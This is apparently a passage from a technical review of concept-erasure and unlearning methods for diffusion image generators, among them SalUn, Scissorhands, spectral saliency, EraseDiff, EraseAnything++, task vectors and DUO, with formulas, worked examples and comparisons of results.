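Fan and colleagues compared SalUn with ESD and with Forget-Me-Not, which trains the cross-attention layers to attend less to the concept. They erased each Imagenette class in turn, prompted the model with the class name and ran a classifier on the output. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images that the classifier did not assign to the erased class. FID measures the quality of images of the other classes.

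| Erased class | SalUn: accuracy | SalUn: FID | ESD: accuracy | ESD: FID | Forget-Me-Not: accuracy | Forget-Me-Not: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 99.6% | 0.90 | 98.6% | 1.91 | 23.8% | 1.32 |
| Tench (a fish) | 100% | 2.53 | 99.4% | 1.22 | 42.4% | 1.63 |
| Golf ball | 98.8% | 1.45 | 99.6% | 0.80 | 15.4% | 1.05 |
| Average of ten | 99.8% | 1.22 | 99.4% | 1.49 | 42.5% | 1.30 |

SalUn and ESD both removed nearly every object, while Forget-Me-Not failed more often than it succeeded. SalUn's average FID was better than ESD's, but ESD had the lower score for four classes and SalUn for six.

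ESD's accuracy here is far higher than in its developers' own test, where a classifier still recognised 54.2% of churches after erasure. The tests were set up differently, and these percentages depend heavily on such details, so the comparison between SalUn and ESD within one experiment is more trustworthy than either number by itself.

Retraining Stable Diffusion would take too much computation, but on CIFAR-10 SalUn can be compared with a retrained model. SalUn needed 1,000 updates and retraining took 80,000. Both had an unlearning accuracy of 100%, and their FIDs were close, at 11.21 for SalUn and 11.69 for retraining. ESD also reached 100%, but its FID was 17.37. Fan and colleagues suspect that ESD's success is partly due to poor images, since a classifier won't recognise an airplane in a picture that shows nothing clearly.

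SalUn's nudity test used the collection of mostly indirect prompts on which Selective Amnesia had done worse than ESD. SalUn produced fewer detections of every type of exposed body part than ESD, Forget-Me-Not or the original model. Its largest advantage over ESD was for male and female breasts. An edit trained on images from one explicit prompt therefore carried over to many prompts that don't mention nudity. A change to a single word would not carry over this far, but the model still receives these prompts through the text encoder, which may place them close to the explicit one.

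### Scissorhands: overwrite, then repair

Wu and Harandi doubt that relabelling can remove information. Neural networks can learn a good deal about data even when its labels are random, so a model trained on forget images with the wrong labels might still store what those images look like. Scissorhands therefore begins by destroying some of the weights.

To find them, it borrows a score from network pruning, the practice of deleting weights that a network can do without. Connection sensitivity estimates how the loss on the forget set would change if one set a single weight to zero:

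$$s_j = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\ell(\theta)-\ell(\theta \text{ with } \theta_j=0)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_j}\,\theta_j\right]$$

Computing the exact difference would take a separate pass through the data for every weight. The approximation on the right gives all the scores in one pass. It assumes the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight shrinks to zero, which can be badly wrong for a large weight.

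A weight that helps the model generate the concept has a negative score under this formula, because removing it would raise the loss. Ranking by the signed score would put such weights at the bottom. Wu and Harandi explain the score in terms of how much a weight affects the loss, so the sensible reading is that weights are ranked by absolute value.

Scissorhands replaces the highest-scoring weights with random values drawn from a uniform distribution. In the classification experiments, the settings that worked reliably replaced at most about a tenth of the weights. A small part of the forget set can be enough to find these high-scoring weights. Wu and Harandi used about 3% of one large forget set from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

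The random numbers also damage everything else the model can do, so a repair stage follows. It trains all the weights, including those that Scissorhands didn't overwrite, on

$$L(\theta) = \ell(\theta;D_r) - \lambda\,\ell(\theta;D_f)$$

This lowers the error on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. But the two sets may have much in common. Relearning to draw clothed people means relearning to draw skin, faces and bodies, which could bring back some of the ability to draw naked people.

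Scissorhands guards against this by adjusting every update. Let $g_o$ be the gradient of the combined loss and $g_f$ the gradient of the forget-set loss. A step in the direction $-g$ changes the forget-set loss by about $-\eta\,\langle g_f,g\rangle$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss won't fall as long as the inner product isn't positive. So the method looks for the $g$ closest to $g_o$ that satisfies this condition:

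$$\min_g\ \tfrac12\|g-g_o\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle g_f,g\rangle\le 0$$

The answer is $g = g_o - v^* g_f$. If $\langle g_o,g_f\rangle$ is negative or zero, then $v^*=0$ and the original gradient is already acceptable. Otherwise

$$v^* = \frac{\langle g_o,g_f\rangle}{\|g_f\|^2}$$

which removes exactly the part of the update that would make the model better at the concept. EraseDiff treats the same conflict between forgetting and retaining as a two-level optimisation problem.

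The guarantee holds only for small steps and, in practice, only for the batch of images that supplied the gradient. It also covers only the loss on concept images paired with the concept's own prompts, so repair could restore the model's ability to denoise the same images under the null prompt without violating the condition.

### An example with four weights

The two selection rules can pick entirely different weights, as in this invented example of a network with four weights. The third column gives the derivative of the loss on the forget set.

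| Weight | Value | Derivative | SalUn score | Scissorhands score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| B | −0.10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

SalUn ranks the weights by the size of the derivative. The median is 0.45, so it selects B and D and leaves A and C fixed. Scissorhands multiplies the derivative by the weight, which puts A first and D last. It chooses A if it overwrites one weight, and adds C if it overwrites two, so it would then change the same two weights that SalUn leaves fixed.

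This is because B and D are small. The loss is very sensitive to changes in them, but setting them to zero changes them only slightly. The loss is less sensitive to changes in A, but A is so large that setting it to zero is a big change.

Suppose we take one training step with SalUn at a learning rate of 0.1, and the gradient of its training loss is (0.4, −0.5, 0.2, −0.2). The mask sets the entries for A and C to zero, so A stays at 2.00 and C at 0.50, while B moves from −0.10 to −0.05 and D from 0.05 to 0.07. A and C stay fixed at every later step, even if A turns out to have the largest gradient, because SalUn doesn't recompute the mask.

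Scissorhands first replaces A with a random number, say 0.03. The gradients now have to come from the damaged network. Suppose they are

$$g_o=(-0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.3),\qquad g_f=(-0.4,\ 0,\ 0.2,\ 0)$$

The negative first entries mean that a larger A would improve both the combined objective and the drawing of the concept. The inner product is 0.22 and $\|g_f\|^2$ is 0.20, so $v^*=1.1$ and the adjusted gradient is

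$$g=(-0.06,\ 0.2,\ -0.12,\ 0.3)$$

One step would raise A from 0.03 to 0.08 without the adjustment, but only to 0.036 with it. The adjusted step also changes B to −0.12, C to 0.512 and D to 0.02. The adjustment only blocks steps that improve the concept, so A can still grow when other weights offset the effect.

### Results for Scissorhands

Wu and Harandi erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with about 400 images generated from the same four words that Heng and Soh had used for Selective Amnesia. The retain set was about 400 images of clothed people. They trained SalUn on the same images for comparison.

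When they prompted the models with those four words, the detector found no exposed sensitive body parts in 1,000 images from either method. This is an easy test because the models were trained on the same prompts. On the mostly indirect prompts, Scissorhands had fewer detections of feet than SalUn but more of female breasts and genitalia. Wu and Harandi checked the flagged images and found that seven of the nine flagged for breasts were false alarms, and that none of those flagged for genitalia showed any. That leaves two real failures, which is too few to rank the methods.

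The methods differed more in how well they preserved the rest of the model. Wu and Harandi had the models with nudity erased generate images from 30,000 captions in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Scissorhands had the better FID, 19.45 compared with SalUn's 25.06, and its images matched their captions better, with a CLIP score of 30.73 compared with 28.91. On Imagenette, both methods had an unlearning accuracy of 100%. Scissorhands again had the better FID, 1.09 compared with 1.49, but a slightly lower CLIP score. So Scissorhands did no more visible damage by overwriting weights and then training the whole network than SalUn did by training half of it.

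The best evidence for a deeper kind of forgetting comes from image classifiers. Wu and Harandi made classifiers forget a random 10% of their training images, then counted how many epochs of further training they needed to regain their original accuracy on those images. SalUn's models took an average of 24 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 42 on CIFAR-100, while the Scissorhands models took more than 200 on both.

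This large difference fits the suspicion that relabelling leaves information behind. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's classifier still recognised 88.6% of the forgotten images, while a model retrained without them recognised 75.1%. But Scissorhands' classifier recognised only 68.8%, so the method had done more than remove what the model learned from those images. Its slow relearning may partly reflect that extra damage. Wu and Harandi don't give a relearning time for the retrained model, which would show how many epochs relearning takes when the information is absent.

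The adjustment to the gradient helped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten images was 98.1% without it and 95.4% with it, compared with 94.8% after retraining. But Scissorhands was slower than SalUn, taking 18% of the time needed for retraining compared with SalUn's 7.5%. Wu and Harandi acknowledge that in diffusion models, some erasure was incomplete and forgetting was hard to balance against image quality.

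### Does it matter which weights change?

Both methods rest on the assumption that gradients can identify weights specially connected to the concept. Fan and colleagues tested this by replacing SalUn's mask with a random one of the same size. On the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, the random mask produced noisy images for "airplane" and worse pictures of several other classes. They present this as evidence that saliency is essential for image generation, although the comparison is based on a set of sample images.

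SalUn also adds its saliency mask to older unlearning methods for classifiers. It measures the average gap from a retrained model across four accuracy-related scores. For training on random labels, the mask reduced the gap from 7.15 to 1.15 percentage points when the model had to forget 10% of its data. For gradient ascent, the gap barely changed, from 4.12 to 4.06. These tests only compare results with and without the mask, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right weights and how much from changing fewer of them.

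*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compares SalUn's mask with random masks of equal size in image classifiers, and measures how well the forgotten class can be recovered from the network's internal representations. On CIFAR-10, the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, and an equivalence test confirmed that the two were practically the same. The largest exception was the frog class, at 5.7 points. On CIFAR-100, the results varied more, but neither kind of mask was consistently better at any of the four sparsity levels tested.

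The two findings can both be true, because one concerns what a classifier still represents internally and the other concerns the images a diffusion model generates. A random mask could erase a class just as well and still do more harm to the other classes. But the classifier result weakens the idea that SalUn finds where a network stores a class. If changing any random half of the weights works, the information is probably spread widely.

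The number of weights changed matters. With only 10% of the weights fixed, SalUn removed airplanes but made the other images worse, and with 90% fixed it failed to remove them. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that fixing the usual 50% of the weights ruined image quality in generators that make a picture in a single pass. Its version of SalUn keeps 95% fixed.

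Both rules are also limited because they score weights on the forget set alone. A weight may have a large gradient on pictures of churches simply because it helps draw edges or sky in any picture. *Forget-It-All* (2026) tries to correct for this by looking for neurons that respond to the concept in particular and not to general background patterns. It uses no gradients, and computes its score from the weights and the signals passing through them.

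### Spectral saliency: filtering directions

Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, keep SalUn's loss but change what the mask selects. A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does the gradient of the loss with respect to them. SalUn treats each entry separately. Spectral Saliency Unlearning (SSU) breaks the gradient matrix into patterns that each involve many weights at once, using the singular value decomposition:

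$$G_u = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

$G_u$ is the gradient of the whole unlearning loss, which covers forgetting and retaining. Each term is one direction of change, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. SSU keeps the strongest directions and drops the rest. In the image-generation experiments, it keeps half of all directions. SSU repeats this selection at each training step, whereas SalUn's mask stays the same throughout.

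Bai and colleagues argue that weak directions are often ones in which forgetting and retaining conflict. Write $G_u=G_f+G_r$ for the gradients of the two objectives. Then

$$\sigma_i^2=\|G_fv_i\|^2+\|G_rv_i\|^2+2\,\langle G_fv_i,G_rv_i\rangle$$

If the first two terms are large but $\sigma_i$ is small, the inner product must be strongly negative. For example, if both vectors have length 1 and $\sigma_i=0.5$, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.875, so they point in nearly opposite directions. If the conflict is strong enough, a small enough step along that direction improves one objective only by harming the other.

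They offer the same argument as an explanation for SalUn. If a weight has a derivative of 0.50 for forgetting and −0.45 for retaining, the sum is 0.05, and any small step helps one goal and hurts the other, so it would be better to leave that weight alone. But SalUn's mask uses the gradient of the original training loss on the forget set, before unlearning begins, rather than this sum. A weight can have a large derivative there even if the two goals conflict. The argument supports a mask based on the combined gradient more than it supports SalUn's mask.

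Bai and colleagues tested SSU on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model in five runs, each erasing a different class. The table gives the averages. SFRon is another unlearning method that weights its updates by saliency.

| Method | Images still recognised as the erased class | FID on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | 4.6% | 23.3 |
| SFRon | 1.5% | 19.7 |
| SalUn | 0.6% | 20.6 |
| SSU | 0.2% | 15.7 |

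SSU's FID was 24% lower than SalUn's, and the score improved for all five classes. SSU fully erased four of them, but 1% of the images for "cat" still showed a cat. In this model, SSU filtered only the convolutional layers and used SalUn's ordinary mask elsewhere. The decomposition added almost no time.

The improvement was smaller for Stable Diffusion on Imagenette. SSU and SalUn both left 0.2% of images recognisable. SSU lowered the average FID from SalUn's 1.55 to 1.24, but raised it for two of the ten classes, English springers and chain saws. The average gain is also no bigger than the variation in SalUn's FID between papers, which was 1.22 in Fan and colleagues' experiments, 1.49 in Wu and Harandi's and 1.55 in the SSU experiments.

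Bai and colleagues also tried applying SSU's filter to different layers of Stable Diffusion. Filtering only cross-attention gave the best FID, 1.24, compared with 1.28 for all layers and 1.29 for either the convolutions or the fully connected layers. They suggest that cross-attention carries the concepts, while filtering every layer disturbs low-level visual features. The differences in FID are too small to establish this, and in each case any layers SSU did not filter were still training under SalUn's mask.

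## EraseDiff: erasing and preserving as a two-level problem

EraseDiff calculates how far each step should go towards forgetting and towards retaining. Wu, Le and colleagues introduced the method in *EraseDiff* (2024). Their team included both developers of Scissorhands and presented the work at the computer-vision conference CVPR as *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2025). EraseDiff keeps every direction, whereas Bai and colleagues drop those in which forgetting and retaining conflict.

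The two goals conflict because erasing birds tends to damage the model's images of airplanes, and repairing those tends to bring back the birds. Wu and colleagues observed both effects when they tried to erase birds and ships from a CIFAR-10 model. For each of these two classes, they measured the FID between generated and real images, so a high score here means successful erasure.

In one attempt, they raised the model's error on birds and ships for ten epochs and then trained it on the other eight classes. After 100 epochs of this further training, the FID was 31 for birds and 27 for ships, compared with 20 and 12 in the original model, so the model had largely regained its ability to generate both classes. In another attempt, they combined the two goals in a single loss, the error on the retain set minus $\alpha$ times the error on the forget set. With $\alpha=0.3$, the FIDs for birds and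 ships were only 33 and 23. With $\alpha=0.5$, they rose to 175 and 77, but the average FID of the other classes also rose, from 15 to 53.

### What the forget images are trained towards

Like Selective Amnesia, EraseDiff avoids raising an error without limit and lowers a different one instead. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to a forget image as usual, but trains the denoiser to predict a wrong target $\hat\epsilon$:

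$$f(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\sim D_f,\,\epsilon,\,\hat\epsilon,\,t}\,\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

The target depends on the experiment.

| Experiment | What it erases | Target for the forget images | Input given with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classes such as birds and ships | Uniform noise, or a random class label | Its class label |
| UTKFace (faces) | Faces labelled "Indian" | Uniform noise | Its ethnicity label |
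| CelebA and CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) | Blond hair or glasses | Uniform noise | None |
| Imagenette, with Stable Diffusion | One object class | Another class | Its own prompt |
| Nudity, with Stable Diffusion | Nudity | "a photo of pokemon" | Its own prompt |

With uniform noise, every entry of $\hat\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The denoiser can't learn to predict these numbers because they are unrelated to its input. The prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, so a perfectly trained network would return 0.5 in every position for any noisy bird image. The sampler would then subtract the same amount everywhere and leave the noise in place, which fits the mostly unrecognisable pictures that Wu and colleagues got. *ReTrack* (2025), a later paper on removing individual training images, describes training on this noise as guiding the predictions towards pure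 noise, which isn't strictly accurate because the predictions would approach a constant.

The CelebA models take no label or prompt, so erasure can't target a concept's name and has to change the image prior directly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss pairs each forget image with its label. When training these models, Wu and colleagues replaced the label with the null input 10% of the time. If they also did this during erasure, about a tenth of the forget images trained the null prediction directly.

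The substitutes used with Stable Diffusion make the loss more like SalUn's, since the model could satisfy it just by responding differently to the erased prompt. To erase nudity, Wu and colleagues trained only the layers outside cross-attention, but these can still learn to respond differently to the cross-attention layers' output.

### The two levels

Let $L(\theta)$ be the ordinary training loss on the retain set. EraseDiff looks for the weights with the lowest $L$ among those that erase as well as possible:

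$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\phi f(\phi)$$

The inner problem, in $\phi$, erases the concept, and the outer problem preserves everything else. To turn this into something a computer can optimise, Wu and colleagues rewrite the constraint as a gap:

$$h(\theta)=f(\theta)-\min_{\phi\mid\theta}f(\phi)\le 0$$

The notation $\phi\mid\theta$ means that the search for the minimum starts from the current weights. The gap can't be negative, and it reaches zero when further training on the wrong targets no longer lowers $f$. Subtracting the minimum matters because $f$ itself never reaches zero when the targets are random.

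Each update has the form $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\delta$, with learning rate $\eta$. If preservation were the only goal, $\delta$ would be $\nabla L$. EraseDiff takes the closest direction to $\nabla L$ that also closes the gap at some minimum rate $a>0$:

$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\|\delta-\nabla L\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\nabla h,\delta\rangle\ge a$$

If $\nabla L$ already meets the condition, it is the answer. Otherwise the nearest acceptable direction lies exactly on the boundary, and the shortest way there is along $\nabla h$. So $\delta=\nabla L+\lambda\nabla h$ for some positive $\lambda$. Putting this into $\langle\nabla h,\delta\rangle=a$ and solving for $\lambda$ covers the second case, and both cases together give

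$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{a-\langle\nabla h,\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\right\}$$

Wu and colleagues suggest $a=\eta\|\nabla h\|^2$. The method is first-order, so it needs gradients but no second derivatives. To estimate $\nabla h$, it copies the current weights, trains the copy on $f$ for $K$ steps to get $\phi^K$, and subtracts the gradient of $f$ at $\phi^K$ from the gradient of $f$ at $\theta_k$.

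The rule resembles Scissorhands' repair stage, but Scissorhands only blocks steps that would improve the concept, whereas EraseDiff requires some progress in erasing it.

### One update by hand

Suppose an invented network has two weights, both 0.5, and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1, and that $\nabla L=(2,1)$. The changes in loss below are first-order estimates, which are accurate only for small steps.

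Suppose first that the gradients agree, with $\nabla h=(1,1)$. Their inner product is 3, which exceeds the required rate of $a=0.1\times2=0.2$. The preservation gradient already meets the condition, so $\lambda=0$ and $\delta=(2,1)$. The weights become 0.3 and 0.4. The retain loss falls by 0.5 and the erasure gap by 0.3.

Now suppose they conflict, with $\nabla h=(-1,1)$. The inner product is −1, so ordinary training on the retain set would widen the gap by 0.1. The formula gives

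$$\lambda=\frac{0.2-(-1)}{2}=0.6,\qquad \delta=(2,1)+0.6\,(-1,1)=(1.4,\ 1.6)$$

The weights become 0.36 and 0.34. The retain loss falls by 0.44, slightly less than before, and the gap narrows by 0.02.

Erasure therefore makes only the minimum required progress when the goals conflict, and most of the step still goes to preservation. According to *ReTrack*, the calculated weight makes every step lower both losses, which holds unless the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. In that case, no step of useful size can lower both, and the rule closes the gap by letting the retain loss rise.

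Wu and colleagues offer the calculated weight as an option but fix $\lambda$ at 0.1 by default. In the conflict above, a fixed weight of 0.1 would widen the gap by 0.08. Their detailed version of the algorithm also treats $f(\phi^K)$ as a constant, so it drops out of the gradient. With $\lambda$ fixed as well, each update is the same as it would be for the ordinary weighted sum $L+\lambda f$, and the inner training loop has no effect on it.

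EraseDiff also proves that its algorithm stops at a Pareto optimal point, where neither loss can fall without the other rising. The proof assumes that the inner problem is solved exactly. Even then, the theorem doesn't limit how much quality the other images lose on the way to that point.

### Forgetting classes and nudity

Wu and colleagues compared EraseDiff with retraining and three simpler methods on CIFAR-10. One of the simpler methods, BlindSpot, briefly trains a new network on the retain set and then makes the original model imitate it. The last column shows the average of the FIDs for the eight classes the model should keep.

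| Method | Images recognised as the erased classes | FID on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 15 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1.4% | 15 |
| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 70.0% | 19 |
| Raising the error on the forget set | 43.6% | 307 |
| BlindSpot | 11.7% | 233 |
| EraseDiff | 0.3% | 27 |

EraseDiff was the only fast method that erased both classes and still produced usable images, although their quality fell. It took about ten minutes on an A100 GPU, compared with 27 hours for retraining. It used about 8,000 real images from the other classes. When Wu and colleagues replaced these with generated images, the average FID rose to 33, so the method can work without the original retain data, but image quality drops further.

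Wu and colleagues' comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the two-level form. The failed attempts with birds and ships raised the error on forget images, while EraseDiff trained the model toward a fixed kind of target for those images. Some, perhaps most, of EraseDiff's advantage could come from that target.

The model also behaves differently from one that never learned the erased classes. Given the label for birds or ships, the retrained model drew random images from what it knew, with FIDs of 152 for birds and 140 for ships. EraseDiff's images had FIDs of 256 and 294. The method taught the model to fail on these labels, which goes beyond removing what it had learned from the training images. Wu and colleagues point out that EraseDiff's weights ended up about as close to the retrained model's as any method's did. But the network with an FID of 307 was equally close, so this distance is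 weak evidence of what a model can draw.

They also erased airplanes from Heng and Soh's CIFAR-10 model. After 210 steps the FID was 8.93, compared with the 9.08 that Heng and Soh reported for Selective Amnesia. Each step took less than half as long as a step of Selective Amnesia, even without counting the time that method needs to estimate the Fisher information.

On UTKFace, a classifier recognised 76% of the faces generated for the erased label before erasure and none afterwards. FIDs for the other three labels rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points. When Wu and colleagues removed blond hair from an unconditional CelebA model, the FID rose from 8.95 to 10.70, whereas subtracting the forget loss raised it to at least 12.35. With other unconditional models, images that would have shown the erased class or attribute either showed something else or became unrecognisable.

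*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* uses EraseDiff to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It tests the edited model on I2P, the collection of mostly indirect prompts used for ESD and SalUn, and on ordinary COCO captions. In the sample images, the model avoids nudity on the I2P prompts and still draws everyday scenes from the captions.

In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) got much worse results when they used the noise targets to erase individual images. They tried to remove six faces separately from an unconditional model of celebrity faces, with 60 training steps for each. To test erasure, they added moderate noise to the target face, had the model remove it, and measured how similar the result was to the original. EraseDiff reduced the similarity from 0.87 to 0.19, but the FID of the model's ordinary output rose from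 30 to 118. Since the model had become much worse at drawing faces generally, the low similarity is weak evidence that it had specifically forgotten the target face. Their own method reduced the similarity to 0.36, with an FID of 25.

A single face shares nearly all its features with the faces the model should keep, so the conflict is probably worse than for birds and airplanes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested groups of images with a lot in common.

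### EraseAnything++: the constraint reversed

Newer image generators such as Flux replace the older denoiser with a transformer trained as a rectified flow, which learns a nearly straight path between noise and image. The network predicts a velocity along this path instead of the noise. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, apply constrained optimisation to Flux and to the video generator Open-Sora. They reverse the roles of the two goals: the method erases as fast as it can while the preservation loss $L_p$ rises by no more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $L_e$ for the erasure loss, the direction is

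$$d=\nabla L_e+\lambda\nabla L_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{-\langle\nabla L_p,\nabla L_e\rangle-\varepsilon}{\|\nabla L_p\|^2}\right\}$$

For the conflicting gradients in the example above, with $\varepsilon=0.05$, this gives $\lambda=0.19$ and $d=(-0.62,\ 1.19)$. The erasure loss falls by 0.18 and the preservation loss rises by 0.005. EraseDiff's rule would narrow its erasure gap by only 0.02 in the same situation. To avoid computing two separate gradients, Fan and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from the change in the preservation loss after each step, so $\lambda$ grows if that loss rises too quickly.

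In a test on celebrities, PCGrad and MGDA, two general methods that treat conflicting goals equally, preserved other people slightly better than this rule but left more of the erased celebrities. When the target was nudity, a detector found 236 exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts with no tolerance and 182 at the default tolerance of 0.05, compared with 605 for the original Flux model. At the default, the FID on ordinary captions was 21.7, compared with 21.3 for the original model. UCE had slightly fewer detections, 173, but an FID of 30.7.

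EraseAnything++ defines the concept with prompts. Its erasure loss is ESD's with velocities instead of noise predictions, plus a penalty on attention to the concept's word. The method generates six to ten images for training, but uses them in the preservation loss. The trained weights are small additions to layers that process the text, so most of the network that draws the image is unchanged. UnlearnDiffAtk, a test that searches for prompts that bring back an erased concept, still recovered nudity at a rate of 68.8%.

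## The case that training on images removes the concept itself

Supporters of image-based erasure expect an erased concept to return, as nudity did in EraseAnything++, when the method defines the concept with words. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* that a developer who erases "nudity" still has to deal with "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", and that nobody can list every adversarial prompt in advance. They also argue that text-based training leaves the visual concept in place and only makes the model behave as if it couldn't understand the prompt. They prefer to train on images of the concept so that the model can't draw it, whatever the input.

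Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, give evidence for the first part of this argument. Most of the vectors that a denoiser can receive as a prompt don't correspond to any word. In the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, Pham and colleagues found vectors that produce Van Gogh's style both near the vector for his name and far from it. After erasure with ESD, they found them only far from the name, so ESD had blocked only a small region around the words it was trained on.

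### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent is the most direct way to act on images. It reverses the ordinary training loss on the forget set:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\sim D_f,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

Lowering this loss makes the model worse at removing noise from pictures of the concept, and training has to stop early to preserve the rest of what the model has learned. Lu and colleagues used 500 generated images per concept and stopped after 60 steps, or after only 10 for English springers and garbage trucks.

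Each training image came with its prompt, so a model could in principle raise its error only on prompts like these. But at low noise levels the prediction depends mainly on the image. Much of the gradient at those levels therefore probably goes to weights that process the image, and the change is likely to affect other prompts too.

The method of Pham and colleagues leaves the prompt out altogether. They first fine-tune the denoiser to draw the concept *better*, using 15 generated and 15 real images with an empty caption. The resulting change in the weights is the task vector $\tau$, and they subtract a multiple of it from the original weights:

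$$\tau=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta^*,\qquad \theta=\theta^*-\alpha\tau$$

If the error changes at a roughly constant rate along this line, the subtraction raises the error on the concept by about $\alpha$ times as much as fine-tuning lowered it. The fine-tuning is stable because it lowers an error that can't fall below zero. The user chooses the strength $\alpha$ afterwards. The empty caption matters most because it makes the fine-tuning act on the null prediction, so the subtraction changes the image prior directly.

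Pham and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that draws handwritten digits and takes a vector of eight numbers instead of a text prompt. They erased zero from one copy of the model by training it to draw other digits when given the vector for zero, and from a second copy by subtracting a task vector. When given the vector for zero, the first copy drew a zero 1.4% of the time and the second 0.4%. Both drew the other digits correctly 97.3% of the time.

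They then searched the whole input space. For each entry of the vector they allowed $L$ evenly spaced values, which gives a grid $D_L$ of $L^8$ possible inputs. Their measure of safety is the coarsest grid that contains an input $p$ for which the model $G$ draws the erased digit with a probability above some threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$L_{\text{uncond}}=\min\Big\{L:\ \max_{p\in D_L}P\big(G(p)\text{ shows a zero}\big)>\varepsilon\Big\}$$

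With five values per entry, the grid had about 390,000 inputs, and some of them made the retrained copy draw zeros with very high probability. The copy edited with the task vector was much less likely to draw zeros on every grid tested.

This is good evidence for erasing without a prompt, but weaker evidence for training on images, because the copy that failed had also trained on images. It learned to draw other digits when given the input for zero, which is essentially what the forgetting term of Selective Amnesia trains a model to do.

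Stable Diffusion's input space is too large to search exhaustively, and a value of $\alpha$ that blocks the concept's name may not block other inputs. Pham and colleagues therefore collect 100 vectors that produce the concept in the original model, at a range of distances from its name. They use these vectors to choose $\alpha$ and to decide which layers to leave unedited, because a larger $\alpha$ does more harm to unrelated images.

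They tested the result with textual inversion, a white-box test that looks for an artificial word vector that lets the erased model reproduce example images of the concept. The table gives average recovery rates for ten object classes. The original model scored 77.9% on prompts that name the object.

| Method | Named in the prompt | Textual inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 10.8% | 0.2% |
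| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |

Task vectors did worst when the prompt simply named the object and best against textual inversion. For French horns, the name still produced the object 26.1% of the time, while the vectors learned by textual inversion never did. The 0.2% result therefore can't be the upper limit on what the edited model can draw. Textual inversion uses the model's error on pictures of the concept to search for a vector that produces it. Subtracting a task vector raises that error, which may make such a vector harder to find even where one exists.

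### Learning from pairs of images

Raising a model's error on a picture of a naked woman in a forest also makes it forget women and forests. Park and colleagues' Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) addresses this by training on a second picture that shows what the model should keep. They generate an unsafe image, add noise until only its coarse layout remains, and have the original model denoise it with guidance towards "dressed" and away from "naked". This produces a second picture that differs from the first mainly in the clothes.

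DUO trains the model to prefer the safe picture $x^+$ to the unsafe one $x^-$. Write $d(x)$ for how much the error on an image has risen since training began:

$$d(x)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\|^2$$

The preference loss is then

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x^-)-d(x^+)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. (The printed formula has a plus sign inside the term for the unsafe image, but Park and colleagues' explanation requires a minus.) The loss falls as the error on the unsafe picture rises relative to the error on the safe one.

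Unlike gradient ascent, the loss pushes the model less as training succeeds. With $\beta=500$, a gap of 0.01 between the two changes in error cuts the push to about 1% of its initial strength. With $\beta=100$ it would still be at 54%, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the original. Park and colleagues found that this weakening wasn't enough to protect other images. They added a term that keeps the model's prediction for pure noise close to the original model's. Training can still change how the model handles noisy images that contain some of the picture.

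The published loss contains no prompt, and Park and colleagues left the cross-attention layers untrained to make the erasure depend less on text. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two sets of black-box adversarial prompts and with textual inversion. In every test, a detector found no nudity in nearly 90% of the images. The FID on ordinary captions stayed between 13.59 and 13.65, compared with 13.52 for the original model and 14.07 for ESD. About 64 pairs were enough, and more made little difference. Violence was harder to erase. Park and colleagues had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, and the defence was less complete.

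In the textual-inversion test, the prompts produced completely corrupted images rather than pictures of clothed people, and a nudity detector counts corrupted images as successes. Park and colleagues report that they could hardly block this test unless the output stopped looking like a natural image. They infer that a defence against someone with access to the weights has to remove the model's internal features for the concept. Corrupted output is consistent with that removal, but it would also occur if the model had just become unstable for unusual inputs. All these tests reach the model through its text input, so none measures the image prior directly.

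### Images used as prompts

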